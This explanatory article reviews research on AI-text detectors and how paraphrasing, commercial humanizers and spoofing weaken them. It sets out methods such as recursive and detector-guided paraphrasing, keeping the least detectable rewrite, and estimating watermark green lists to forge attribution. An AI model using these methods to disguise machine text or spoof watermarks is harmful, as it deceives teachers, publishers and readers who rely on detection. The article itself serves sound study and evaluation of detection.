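# Paraphrasing attacks and the limits of AI-text detection

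## What do AI-text detectors do, and what did the Maryland paper claim?

AI-text detection means deciding, from a text alone, whether a person or a language model wrote it. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word, according to probabilities learned from a large body of text. A detector is a program that scores how likely a text is to be AI-generated and flags it if the score passes a chosen threshold. Teachers run student essays through detectors, and publishers and online platforms want them to guard against plagiarism, spam and fake news.

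In a paraphrasing attack, a second AI model rewrites AI-generated text, and the tester checks whether the detector still flags it. In March 2023, five computer scientists at the University of Maryland reported in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) that paraphrasing weakened every kind of detector they tried. They also proved a limit on how well any detector can do as AI text comes to resemble human text. Replies followed within weeks, one of them from the same department.

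### Four kinds of detector

Zero-shot detectors use a language model's own probabilities and need no training on labelled examples. The simplest version averages the logarithm of the probability the model gives each token in a passage. Models tend to pick probable tokens, so a high average suggests machine output. The method's weakness is that many people also write predictable prose.

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, tried to get around this by comparing a passage with its near neighbours. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), a paper on a more efficient variant, names the three steps perturb, score and compare. To perturb the passage, a separate model called T5 blanks out random two-word spans until about 15% of the words are gone, then fills the gaps with words of its own. In the main experiments it did this 100 times per passage. The language model under suspicion then scores the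 original and all the altered copies. The quantity of interest is the drop:

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

Here x is the original passage, x̃ is an altered copy, and p is the probability under the suspected model. Suppose the model gives a paragraph it wrote a log probability of −300, and the altered copies average −312, a drop of 12. A human-written paragraph might start at −340 with copies averaging −341, a drop of 1. DetectGPT divides the drop by the standard deviation of the copies' scores and flags the passage if the result exceeds a threshold.

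The method assumes that a model's output is near a local peak of the model's own probability function, so almost any edit makes the text less probable. Human writers choose words for other reasons, so an edit to their text may raise or lower its probability. Mitchell and colleagues tested this on 500 news articles and on machine-generated articles that began with the same 30 tokens. For GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, AUROC (explained below; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.81 with the best earlier zero-shot method to 0.95. The standard version needs the suspected model's probabilities, which ChatGPT's public interface did not supply at the time.

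A trained classifier doesn't need that access. Its makers collect texts labelled human or AI, run them through a neural network, and adjust the network until its output distinguishes the two. The Maryland group attacked classifiers that OpenAI had built in 2019 to accompany its GPT-2 model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI took RoBERTa, an existing language model that does not generate text, and trained it further on GPT-2 outputs and on human text from the web. The resulting classifier labelled about 95% of texts correctly when the AI texts came from the largest GPT-2. However, accuracy passed 90% only when texts reached roughly 70 English words, and a classifier trained on text sampled from GPT-2 in one way could drop to around 50%, no better than guessing, on text sampled in another. Classifiers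 generally have to be retrained for each new language model.

Retrieval detectors compare a text with a language model's stored outputs and ignore its style. The company that runs the model stores every output and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its content. When someone submits a text for checking, the detector converts it in the same way, finds the most similar stored entry, and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. An exact copy scores 1.0, and a paraphrase scores somewhat lower but usually still high, because rewording mostly preserves the meaning. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed the method for this reason in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, and estimated that storing ChatGPT's outputs would take only about five terabytes a month. They acknowledged that storing everything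 creates a privacy risk, that the method cannot cover models people download and run themselves, and that a larger store is more likely to contain an entry resembling a human-written text.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model puts into its word choices so that a detector with the key can find it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme in which the key splits the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list at each step. The model is more likely to choose green tokens, and the detector counts them.

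### How to measure a detector

Suppose a detector, at some threshold, flags 10 of 1,000 human texts and 700 of 1,000 AI texts. Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, is 1%. Its true positive rate (TPR), the share of AI texts that it flags, is 70%. Researchers write this as "70% TPR at 1% FPR". Lowering the threshold generally raises both rates. For example, the detector might then flag 900 of the AI texts, but also 100 of the human ones.

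AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves. The 2,000 texts form a million pairs of one human and one AI text. If the AI text scores higher in 950,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.95.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose the 50 most formulaic of the 1,000 human texts score above every AI text, and the other 950 score below every AI text. The AUROC is 0.95, but a threshold that flags only 10 human texts, for an FPR of 1%, flags no AI texts, so the TPR is zero. Krishna and colleagues therefore fixed the FPR at 1% for all the detectors they compared, and said that even 1% is probably too high in practice.

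*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) shows why with a calculation. A detector flags 95% of AI essays (its sensitivity, or TPR) and 5% of human essays (its FPR, which makes its specificity 95%). Students hand in 10,000 essays, of which 1%, or 100, are AI-written. The detector flags 95 of those and 495 of the 9,900 human essays. Only 95 of the 590 flagged essays, about 16%, are AI-written, so a teacher who treats a flag as proof would be wrong about five times in six.

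The share of AI essays in the pile matters as much as the detector. If half of the essays are AI-written, about 95% of the essays the same detector flags are AI-written. A teacher rarely knows that share, but the detector's maker has some control over the FPR. If the FPR in the first example is lowered to 1% and nothing else changes, the detector flags 99 human essays and 95 AI ones, so about half of the flagged essays are AI-written. At an FPR of 0.1%, about nine in ten are.

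A report of "98% AI-generated" does not by itself mean there is a 98% chance that a machine wrote the essay. Schnell points out that the number might be a rescaled model score, the share of sentences that look machine-made, or a probability calculated for a very different mix of texts.

An FPR measured on one group of writers is also weak evidence about another. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers and found an average FPR of 61.3%. When they had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so AI editing made the essays look more human to the detectors. Jiang and colleagues, however, built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test, and reported near-perfect separation of human and AI-generated essays, with no sign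 of a disadvantage for non-native writers. The two results are compatible because Jiang and colleagues tuned and tested their detectors on one standardised kind of essay.

### Three claims and four versions

The Maryland paper made three claims. The first is that paraphrasing lets AI text evade detectors. The second is that attackers can also spoof detectors, which means making human-written text register as AI-generated. An attacker could, for instance, write something derogatory and have it pass for the output of a company's model. The third claim is theoretical. It is an inequality that limits the AUROC of even the best possible detector, and the limit falls as the distributions of human and AI text move closer together. This formalized a concern that Solaiman and colleagues had raised in 2019, when they warned that, "in the limit of generation capabilities", detection from content would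 not be enough, because generated text would mimic the distribution of human text.

Sadasivan and colleagues have changed how strongly they state their claim. In the March 2023 version of their paper, they ran each text through a paraphraser once and attacked watermarks, zero-shot detectors and trained classifiers, but not retrieval detectors. They concluded that, against a sufficiently advanced language model, the best detector "can only perform marginally better than a random classifier".

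The June 2023 version added retrieval detectors and recursive paraphrasing, in which an AI paraphraser rewrites a text several times, each time starting from its previous output. It also extended the theory to cover the pseudorandom number generators that computers use to choose tokens. These generators follow a fixed rule, which could in principle leave traces that set AI text apart. The new theorem shows that a detector with realistic computing time gains almost nothing from such traces.

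By June the group had also backed away from the idea that detection must become no better than chance. They described their central message as a conditional one, that if an adversary wants to evade detection, the adversary's chances improve as language models advance. They acknowledged that most public models are not designed to be stealthy. But the older sentence about a random classifier stayed in the discussion, so a reader of the June text could reach either conclusion.

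Sadasivan and colleagues added Meta's LLaMA-2 as a paraphraser in a further revision. Its abstract mentioned only a "theoretical connection" between AUROC and the distance between the two distributions, and they conceded in the introduction that the theorem was "not a surprising result". They softened their claims further in the January 2025 revision and in the version that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published that year, *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, with the new subtitle "Stress Testing AI Text Detectors Under Various Attacks". The new abstract replaces the "impossibility result" of 2023 with a "theoretical framework", and describes detectors as showing "varying sensitivities" to attack rather than as unreliable "in practical scenarios".

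The softer wording is closer to what the experiments and the proof support, and several of the critics' objections target the early phrasing. Krishna and colleagues, for example, wrote that retrieval "directly contradicts" the impossibility result, because a search through stored outputs works equally well however human the text sounds. That is a fair objection to a claim about all detection, but it has less force against a claim about detectors that see only the text.

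### Two forecasts from one department

The sharpest early disagreement came from a second group with members from the same computer science department, which posted *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* on 10 April 2023, 24 days after the first version of the Maryland paper. Its first author was Souradip Chakraborty, a doctoral student, and its co-authors included Furong Huang, an assistant professor. The university then interviewed Huang and Soheil Feizi, the senior member of the first group, for its article *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?*

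Feizi thought it "very unlikely" that anyone would develop reliable detectors. Feizi argued that the human and AI distributions are so close that nobody can reliably tell which one a single random sentence came from. Feizi also said that a paraphraser reduces even the best detector from 100% accuracy to a coin flip. That claim is stronger than some of the group's own results support, since OpenAI's larger classifier still flagged at least 60% of paraphrased texts at a 1% false positive rate.

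Huang expected detectors to improve with more examples to learn from and longer texts to judge. Amrit Singh Bedi, a co-author, suggested examining whole paragraphs or documents instead of single sentences. Huang's group also argued that human writing is too diverse for a model to imitate easily, and Huang predicted a "constant arms race" between generators and detectors.

The two were closer on practical matters. Both considered the detectors of 2023 flawed, and neither thought a detector had to be perfect to be worth having. Both also wanted evidence from outside the text, and Feizi gave the example of a verified phone number behind a social media account.

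Writing in 2026, Schnell finds no contradiction between the two papers. Sadasivan and colleagues ask what happens when someone pushes the distributions of human and AI text together, while Chakraborty and colleagues ask how much text a detector needs when some distance remains. On that reading, the forecasts differ over how much distance will remain after capable paraphrasing and how much text a detector will usually have, and neither proof can settle those questions.

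## How far does paraphrasing weaken detectors that use no watermark?

Sadasivan and colleagues ran experiments, most of them on news, to test how much of the difference between human and AI text survives a capable paraphraser. They prompted a language model with passages from XSum, a collection of news articles, then compared its output with human text. The main test set had 1,000 human and 1,000 AI passages of about 300 tokens each. Two smaller sets, with passages of about 200 tokens, covered medical text and articles on subjects such as marketing and cybersecurity.

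The AI text came from GPT-2 Medium, two sizes of Meta's OPT model, and Llama-2-13B, all small and old by today's standards. Three other models paraphrased it. Parrot has 222 million parameters, fewer than any of the models whose text it rewrote. DIPPER has 11 billion, and Krishna and colleagues trained it to reword whole paragraphs and reorder their content. Its training data was 6.3 million pairs of paragraphs from novels with several English translations, since two translations of the same paragraph are natural paraphrases of each other. The third paraphraser was LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a general chatbot model instructed to rephrase the text.

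The group ran recursive paraphrasing for up to five rounds. With DIPPER, five rounds took about 36 seconds per passage. In some tests, the attacker had access to the detector, so it could make several rewrites and keep the one with the lowest score. The group tested the zero-shot detectors and trained classifiers against Parrot or LLaMA-2, but the retrieval detector against DIPPER, so these numbers are a poor basis for ranking retrieval against the others.

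The paper uses an intuitive counting argument to explain why paraphrasing works. Suppose people could phrase a sentence in 1,000 natural ways, and the source model would only ever produce 10 of them. A detector can safely flag those 10, but a paraphrase picked at random from the 1,000 will avoid them 99 times out of 100, so the detector will usually miss the AI text. If the model could produce 900 of the phrasings instead, a detector that flagged all 900 would also flag most people who wrote the sentence themselves.

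The argument is weak where it assumes that the paraphraser picks its wording at random. A real paraphraser is also a language model and tends to reuse a limited set of phrasings, which a detector may be able to detect instead.

### Zero-shot detectors and trained classifiers

Paraphrasing GPT-2 text once with Parrot cut DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.965 to 0.598. The TPR at 1% FPR better reflects the practical damage, and the table below lists it for DetectGPT and the two sizes of OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier. In the last column, the attacker kept the best of ten rewrites for GPT-2 news and the best of five for the other texts.

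| Detector | AI text | No attack | One rewrite | Best of several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | GPT-2, news | 59.9% | 8.4% | 0% |
| RoBERTa-Base | GPT-2, news | 88.1% | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| RoBERTa-Large | GPT-2, news | 100% | 92.5% | 79.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large | GPT-2, medical | 90.2% | 60.6% | 45.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large | OPT-1.3B, news | 95.6% | 47.9% | 24.4% |

RoBERTa-Large held up well against paraphrasing on news written by GPT-2, the model OpenAI had built it to detect. On news from OPT-1.3B, one round of paraphrasing halved its detection rate. It flagged under 1% of the AI-written marketing and cybersecurity articles even before paraphrasing, so paraphrasing could barely lower its detection rate there.

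DetectGPT ran in a reduced form, with at most ten altered copies per passage instead of the original 100, but Krishna and colleagues found much the same with its default settings. After DIPPER paraphrased text from the largest GPT-2, DetectGPT's detection rate at 1% FPR fell from 70.3% to 4.6%. They also tested a newer classifier that OpenAI had put online in 2023. It caught only 30% of GPT-3.5's Wikipedia-style text before paraphrasing and 15.6% after. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

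The Maryland paper's introduction reports an AUROC of 0.252 for zero-shot detection and a TPR of 60% for RoBERTa-Large, which are more dramatic than the figures in its body. The 60% comes from the March 2023 version, which used 200 passages and let the attacker query the detector eight times. The TPR was 79% in the later, larger test, but the introduction still gives the old figure. The 0.252 probably also comes from an attack with repeated queries. In the later results, DetectGPT's AUROC is 0.587 after one rewrite and 0.202 when the attacker chooses among ten.

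A detector with an AUROC far below 0.5 still separates human from AI text, but in the wrong direction. The simplest zero-shot detector, which flags text whose tokens are very probable on average, dropped from 0.879 to 0.171 after one pass of Parrot, because the rewritten news was less probable than human news. A detector based on entropy, the language model's uncertainty about each next token, instead improved from 0.617 to 0.916.

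So Parrot replaced one set of machine traces with another rather than making the text resemble human writing. Someone who knew which paraphraser was in use could have looked for the new traces, but that defence was fragile. At a 1% false positive rate, the entropy detector caught 41% of the rewritten texts, but only 6% once the attacker could choose among ten rewrites.

The paper's most recent source model is Llama-2-13B, and the group paraphrased its text recursively with the smaller Llama-2-7B. The table again gives TPRs at 1% FPR. The log-rank detector uses each token's rank in the model's list of likely next tokens. The last four rows are trained classifiers.

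| Detector | No attack | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | 99.2% | 65.2% | 47.6% |
| Log-rank threshold | 98.0% | 56.4% | 38.8% |
| DetectGPT | 61.2% | 20.4% | 6.0% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 64.8% | 60.0% | 52.4% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 67.2% | 40.4% | 30.4% |
| Longformer | 77.2% | 47.6% | 43.2% |
| MAGE | 45.7% | 40.5% | 42.1% |

The two threshold detectors lost half or more of their detection rate. Among the trained classifiers, RoBERTa-Base and Longformer also lost around half, RoBERTa-Large lost about a fifth, and MAGE, which was trained on text from many sources, lost less than a tenth. Trained classifiers were therefore not consistently sturdier, and after five rounds of paraphrasing the crude probability threshold still caught nearly as much as the best of them. For most of the detectors, the first round reduced the detection rate more than the next four combined.

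Before paraphrasing, the probability threshold caught 99% of the text here, against 11% on GPT-2 news and 24% on OPT-1.3B news. The more capable model was much easier to catch by this method, so better models do not necessarily make every detector worse. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) found that text from ChatGPT and Mistral-7B was also more predictable than human text, which they attribute to training that pushes models towards fluent, high-probability wording.

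### The retrieval detector

Retrieval should be the hardest detector to beat by rewording, because it matches texts by meaning. Krishna and colleagues tested it on a store of 15 million AI texts. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 97.3% of single paraphrases of book-style text and 80.4% of paraphrases of Wikipedia-style text. The Wikipedia figure was 90.0% with a store of one million texts, and a commercial chatbot would fill a store far larger than 15 million. Query length matters more than store size. With queries of 20 tokens, the detector caught fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases, and performance levelled off only at about 50 tokens.

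Sadasivan and colleagues agree that retrieval works well after one round of DIPPER. They report that five rounds cut its accuracy from nearly 100% to below about 60%, and to close to 50% when the attacker kept the least detectable of the five versions. In the June 2023 version of the paper, they reported 25%, which does not match the later results, and it is unclear which setting that figure came from.

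The group also reported that spoofing could reduce the retrieval detector's performance to 0%. This works because if someone asks a chatbot to rephrase a human-written essay, the chatbot's version goes into the detector's store, and the original essay will then match it.

Krishna and colleagues had dismissed repeated paraphrasing in a footnote because it would lead to "excessive semantic drift". If they are right, the attack beats retrieval only by changing the meaning so much that it produces a different text, and a weaker match is then the correct result. The Maryland group replies that the drift is small, so their case against retrieval depends on how much of the original is left after five rounds.

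### What five rounds of rewriting do to a text

Sadasivan and colleagues call the loss of quality slight. Their first measure is perplexity, which expresses how badly a language model predicts a text and is usually low for fluent text. A perplexity of 16 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely ones. Paraphrasing once with Parrot raised the perplexity of GPT-2 news from 15.6 to 20.1 and that of OPT-1.3B news from 9.3 to 14.0, an increase of about half. In recursive attacks on watermarked text, choosing the least detectable version raised perplexity by 0.5 to 2.7 points. But perplexity barely changes when a date or name is altered, so it can't show whether the meaning survived.

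To check the quality of the rewrites, the group paid online workers to rate rewrites of 20 passages for each of two paraphrasers, DIPPER and LLaMA-2. Three workers rated each rewrite from 1 to 5, and the group counted a 4 or a 5 as high quality. Averaged over all five rounds of paraphrasing, 70% of DIPPER's rewrites and 83% of LLaMA-2's were rated high quality for preserving the content. For grammar and general text quality, the shares were 89% for DIPPER and 88% for LLaMA-2.

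These results are less reassuring because a 4 means that the rewrite keeps most of the information but differs in some minor factual details. Only a 5 means that the meaning is intact, and workers gave a 5 for content to 35% of DIPPER's rewrites and 28% of LLaMA-2's.

Averaging over the rounds also obscures the results of the last rounds, where the attack on retrieval takes effect. In round five, 61% of DIPPER's ratings were a 4 or a 5, and 17.5% were a 2, a rating that means most of the original information was gone. LLaMA-2's share of 4s and 5s fell from 92% in round one to 80% in round five. With only 20 passages, the numbers are noisy (DIPPER scored 80% in round four), so the trend for DIPPER is uncertain, but they don't support the idea that five rounds leave the content nearly unchanged.

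For a third check, the group rewrote passages containing the answer to a question and had LLaMA-2-13B-Chat look for the answer in the rewritten version. However, their prompt included the correct answer, and the model only had to say whether its own answer matched. A model that always said yes would get a perfect score, so a high score is weak evidence that the rewriting preserved the facts.

The sample rewrites in the paper's appendix are more informative because they show that DIPPER sometimes changes facts. In one, surgeons remove "a large primary cancer and five smaller growths" instead of the patient's appendix. In another, a cyclist's age changes from 35 to 38, and Geraint Thomas's son wins a medal that someone else won in the original.

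The loss of fluency is small, but "slight" understates the loss of content. A spammer may not care if a few facts change, while a student who hands in an essay with invented details takes a real risk. The loss of content is more serious for retrieval, because the drop in detection may be largely due to it.

### Newer detectors and commercial humanizers

Two of the Maryland authors, Sadasivan and Feizi, later helped develop a stronger attack, which uses a detector to guide the paraphrasing. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) reported that this attack reduced TPR at 1% FPR by an average of 88% across eight detectors, two of them for watermarks, while plain paraphrasing reduced it by 30%. The attack also worked against detectors not used to guide it, which makes it more worrying than an attack tuned to one target. Some of the detectors were weak even before the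 attack, though. RoBERTa-Large flagged only 16% of the unaltered AI texts at 1% FPR.

Plain paraphrasing even helped some detectors in the same experiments. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.87 for Fast-DetectGPT, and from 0.77 to 0.88 for RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphraser. Baidya and colleagues saw the same effect in March 2026. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to rewrite 200 AI answers from each of two question-and-answer collections, first lightly and then heavily, and ran five trained classifiers on the results. Light rewriting raised AUROC in nine of ten comparisons. They suggest that the rewriting model adds its own patterns to the existing ones, which fits what happened to the entropy detector in the Maryland data.

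Heavy rewriting lowered detection, but no classifier fell below an AUROC of 0.857 on HC3, the collection their training data came from. On the other collection, one classifier was close to guessing even before the rewriting. The benchmark doesn't report TPR at 1% FPR, which can be very low even when AUROC is 0.857. Its AI answers came from older models, so its results are only a limited guide to the text people submit now.

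Commercial detectors are better than most of these research tools at catching unaltered AI text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts from recent AI models. However, zero errors in 200 human texts is still compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 1.5%.

Commercial "humanizers", tools that people use to make AI text pass as human, can weaken detectors more than ordinary paraphrasing does. In a small test on 49 samples, *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that three commercial detectors scored 81% to 84% on ordinary paraphrases of text from the AI model DeepSeek, and 52% to 71% on humanized versions.

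Detectors did far worse in a larger test. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each of 642 published abstracts twice and write one new abstract from each article. Pangram missed 14% to 19% of these AI versions and GPTZero missed 38% to 44%, depending on the period the original abstracts came from. Most of the misses were rewrites. Pangram missed under 3% of the new abstracts and GPTZero about 15%. After one commercial humanizer had processed the AI versions, both detectors missed at least 96%.

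Neither detector flagged any of the human abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so general unreliability does not explain the failure. But Karr and colleagues tested only one humanizer, and they did not check whether the humanized abstracts were still accurate. They also point out that an author who has an AI model polish their own work is more likely to be flagged than one who humanizes a fully AI-written text, which is awkward for universities. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the human abstracts that Gemini had only reworded.

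Humanizers differ widely in how well they evade detectors. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) audited 11 of them in November 2026, using scores from seven commercial detectors collected by a public leaderboard. The average probability the detectors gave that the output was human was 0.60 or more for nine of the humanizers and below 0.2 for the other two. One humanizer's success, or one detector's failure, is therefore weak evidence about the rest.

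In the same audit, Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases in the source text were still there after humanizing, whereas earlier studies of quality had mostly relied on general ratings. Each tool changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the changes were to quoted phrases that were not actual speech, where rewording may do no harm. But 10 of the 11 tools also changed or dropped numbers or names in at least a fifth of the documents. It remains uncertain whether an attacker must give up accuracy to avoid detection, because the sample had only 20 eligible documents per tool and the tools that evaded detection best were not reliably the ones that changed the most.

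Wang and colleagues also ran five detectors themselves on 92 passages from US federal agencies, AI versions of those passages, and rewrites of the AI versions by a freely downloadable humanizer. Fast-DetectGPT, RADAR and two others reached AUROCs of only 0.65 to 0.69 on the humanized rewrites. Three of the four scored lower still, 0.44 to 0.57, on the AI versions before humanizing, which were hard to detect because they closely followed the human originals.

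The exception was Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question. The researchers asked it who had produced the text, and it scored 0.864 without training for the task. But at its default threshold, it labelled 24% of the human passages as AI. With a threshold that lowered that rate to 5%, it detected 57% of the humanized texts.

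## Do watermarks survive paraphrasing?

A watermark detector only has to test for a pattern that the model's developer chose in advance. Paraphrasing can still damage this pattern by replacing some of the word choices that form it. Researchers disagree about how much of the pattern remains after paraphrasing and how much text a detector needs to find it.

### The green-list watermark

Both Maryland teams mainly tested the scheme from *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Each time the model is about to choose a token, the software does three things:

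1. It uses a secret key and the preceding token to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator picks a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ (for example a quarter), as the green list for this position. All other tokens are red.
3. The software adds a constant, δ, to the model's score for every green token, then turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

With δ = 2, the odds of any green token against any red one rise about sevenfold. This often changes which word the model picks when several have similar scores, but rarely when one is nearly certain. The watermark is therefore weak in code and short factual answers.

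The detector needs the key but not the model. It works out the green list again at each position, counts the green tokens and computes

z = (green count − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

Here T is the number of tokens, γT is the green count expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens and γ is 0.25. Ordinary text would contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the detector finds 100, z is about 8.2. A common threshold is z = 4, which requires about 75 green tokens. By the normal approximation, about 1 human text in 30,000 would reach it. The real rate is somewhat higher because repeated phrases inflate the count, but counting each repeated phrase only once largely fixes this.

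### Five rounds on 300 tokens

Sadasivan and colleagues watermarked 300-token news passages from OPT-13B and then paraphrased them. Before paraphrasing, the detector caught 99.8% of the passages at a 1% false positive rate. Paraphrasing once with DIPPER reduced this to 80.7%, and once with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat to 54.6%. Two rounds brought it below 50% in every setting they tried, and five rounds below 20%.

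Rewording weakens this watermark in two ways. A replacement word is green only as often as chance predicts, and it also changes the green list for the next word, even if the paraphraser kept that word. The signal survives only where the paraphraser keeps two neighbouring tokens together.

Detection was least reliable on short passages. With text from the smaller OPT-1.3B, recursive paraphrasing reduced the detector's accuracy to close to chance on passages of 50 or 100 tokens, the length of many product reviews and social media posts. On 300-token passages from the same model, an attacker who could query the detector and keep the least detectable paraphrase cut the detection rate to 4.0%. This attack fails if the developer keeps the detector private.

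The group also tested a second watermark, by Kuditipudi and colleagues, on text from Llama-2-13B. Its detection rate fell from 98.8% to 53.2% after one round of paraphrasing and to 26.4% after five. In the same experiment, the crude probability threshold and all four trained classifiers had higher detection rates after five rounds. So a watermark isn't necessarily more robust to paraphrasing than a detector that needs no help from the model's developer.

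### Why length helps

The inventors of the green-list scheme replied within months in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). They argued that researchers should measure how much text a detector needs rather than its detection rate at one fixed length. A paraphraser tends to reuse names, long words and stock phrases from the original, which carry over some green tokens. The rewritten text therefore contains slightly more green tokens than expected by chance, and the evidence adds up over a long passage.

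The argument has a simple formula behind it. Let ε be the excess of green tokens that remains, so that the green count is γT(1+ε). Putting this into the formula for z gives

z = εγT / √(γ(1−γ)T) = ε√(γT/(1−γ))

and solving for T gives

T = z²(1−γ) / (ε²γ)

For z = 4 and γ = 0.25, this comes to 48/ε².

| Remaining excess, ε | Share of green tokens | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 192 |
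| 0.25 | 31.25% | 768 |
| 0.1 | 27.5% | 4,800 |

At these lengths, a typical passage just reaches the threshold, so roughly half of such passages would still fall short. Halving the excess quadruples the required length. According to the formula, any excess above zero can be detected with enough text, but 4,800 tokens is around 3,600 words, longer than most student essays, and each further round of paraphrasing can shrink ε again.

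To test the argument, Kirchenbauer and colleagues watermarked text from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with δ = 2 and had GPT-3.5 or DIPPER rewrite it once. The detector's AUROC was above 0.999 before the rewrite. Afterwards, it was above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts that had started at 600. The second result is better than it looks because the detector had less text to analyze: DIPPER had shortened the 600-token texts to about 500 tokens and GPT-3.5 to about 300. GPT-3.5 was partly summarizing, so its rewrites also lost some content.

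The researchers also asked 14 graduate students, all experienced writers, to remove the watermark by hand while keeping the length and meaning, and offered three $100 gift certificates to the best performers. The students removed more of the signal than either machine did, but the detector still caught their rewrites after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. However, this study used a stronger watermark. Vicuna, the chatbot that wrote the passages, varied its word choices less than LLaMA, so the researchers raised δ to 4, which multiplies the odds of a green token by about 55 instead of 7. The 800-token figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the weaker watermark would survive human editing.

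Watermark detection was less reliable when the researchers pasted watermarked fragments into a human-written document, because the human text diluted the signal. With a quarter of the document watermarked, AUROC fell below 0.7 at 200 tokens and below 0.85 at 600. (The paper's introduction reports more than 0.95 for the same mix at 600 tokens, which is hard to reconcile with this result.) If a 600-token document contains 150 watermarked tokens, half of them green, z is about 7.1 for the fragment alone but only about 3.5 for the whole document. A variant called WinMax, which searches for the stretch of text with the highest z, clearly helped when only a tenth of the document carried the watermark but made little difference in milder cases.

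The same paper compared watermarking with the retrieval detector on texts that started at 1,000 tokens. Retrieval matched or beat the watermark on both kinds of machine paraphrase. The watermark did better when fragments were pasted into human writing, because a document that is mostly human writing no longer resembles any stored output. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call watermarking the most reliable approach in their study, but that conclusion depends on the pasting tests. On paraphrasing alone, their results favour retrieval, at least against a single rewrite.

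### Several rounds on long passages

The two teams' numbers look contradictory mainly because they measured different things.

| | Sadasivan and colleagues | Kirchenbauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length before the attack | About 300 tokens, shorter in one test | 200 to 1,000 tokens |
| Rounds of machine paraphrasing | Up to five | One |
| Main measure | TPR at 1% FPR | AUROC, and tokens needed for detection |

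A detector can have an AUROC of 0.9 and still have a low TPR at 1% FPR, so the same detector could produce both sets of results. Neither team tested repeated paraphrasing on long passages, which would best distinguish between their positions.

Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026), in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, have since done so, with up to eight rounds and passages of up to 1,500 tokens. They compared the standard z-score with a new detector that computes z separately in many 50-token windows. It also paraphrases the suspect text again and measures how much each window's score changes, because scores from a real watermark should be steadier than scores produced by chance. The table gives TPR at 1% FPR and an automated score for how well the rewrites preserved the original meaning.

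| Rounds | Standard z-score | New detector | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 35% | 76% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 30% | 70% | 0.80 |
| 8 | 24% | 64% | 0.68 |

The standard detector missed more than half of the texts after a single rewrite, so length alone was not enough for reliable detection. The misses were partly due to a weaker watermark (δ = 1.5). But the new detector's results support the claim that paraphrasing leaves traces of the watermark, even after eight rounds, when Mansouri and colleagues consider the text severely degraded.

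The new detector's performance depends on the paraphraser. After one round of paraphrasing, its AUROC was 0.96 with Mistral-7B and 0.84 with Gemma-7B. It was 0.83 against a paraphraser that other researchers had trained to lower the z-score.

*OpenMarkX* (2025) reports a similar decline for a version of the green-list watermark that a model learns from watermarked training text. The TPR at 1% FPR was 25% after one rewrite by Qwen3.5-9B and 12% after three.

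Kirchenbauer and colleagues concede that "sufficiently motivated attackers" can break a watermark. They defend a narrower use, tracking AI text that people copy, edit and mix without trying to hide its origin. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues went further in *Watermarks in the Sand*, which presents an impossibility result for strong watermarks and an attack that preserves a text's quality but not necessarily its meaning.

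### Spoofing

Spoofing causes the opposite error, in which a detector attributes human writing to a model. Sadasivan and colleagues collected a very large number of outputs from a watermarked OPT-1.3B and, without the key, used word-pair statistics to estimate the green lists that follow 181 common words. A person could use those estimates to write text that the detector classified as watermarked. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.013, so the human-written fakes almost always scored higher than the model's real output.

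The attack is feasible because a single preceding token determines the green list. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend seeding from more tokens, which hides the pattern better. If the seed depended on all four preceding tokens, an attacker working with those 181 words would have about a billion combinations to learn instead of 181. But the watermark would also be more fragile, because a paraphraser that changed any one of the four tokens would change the green list.

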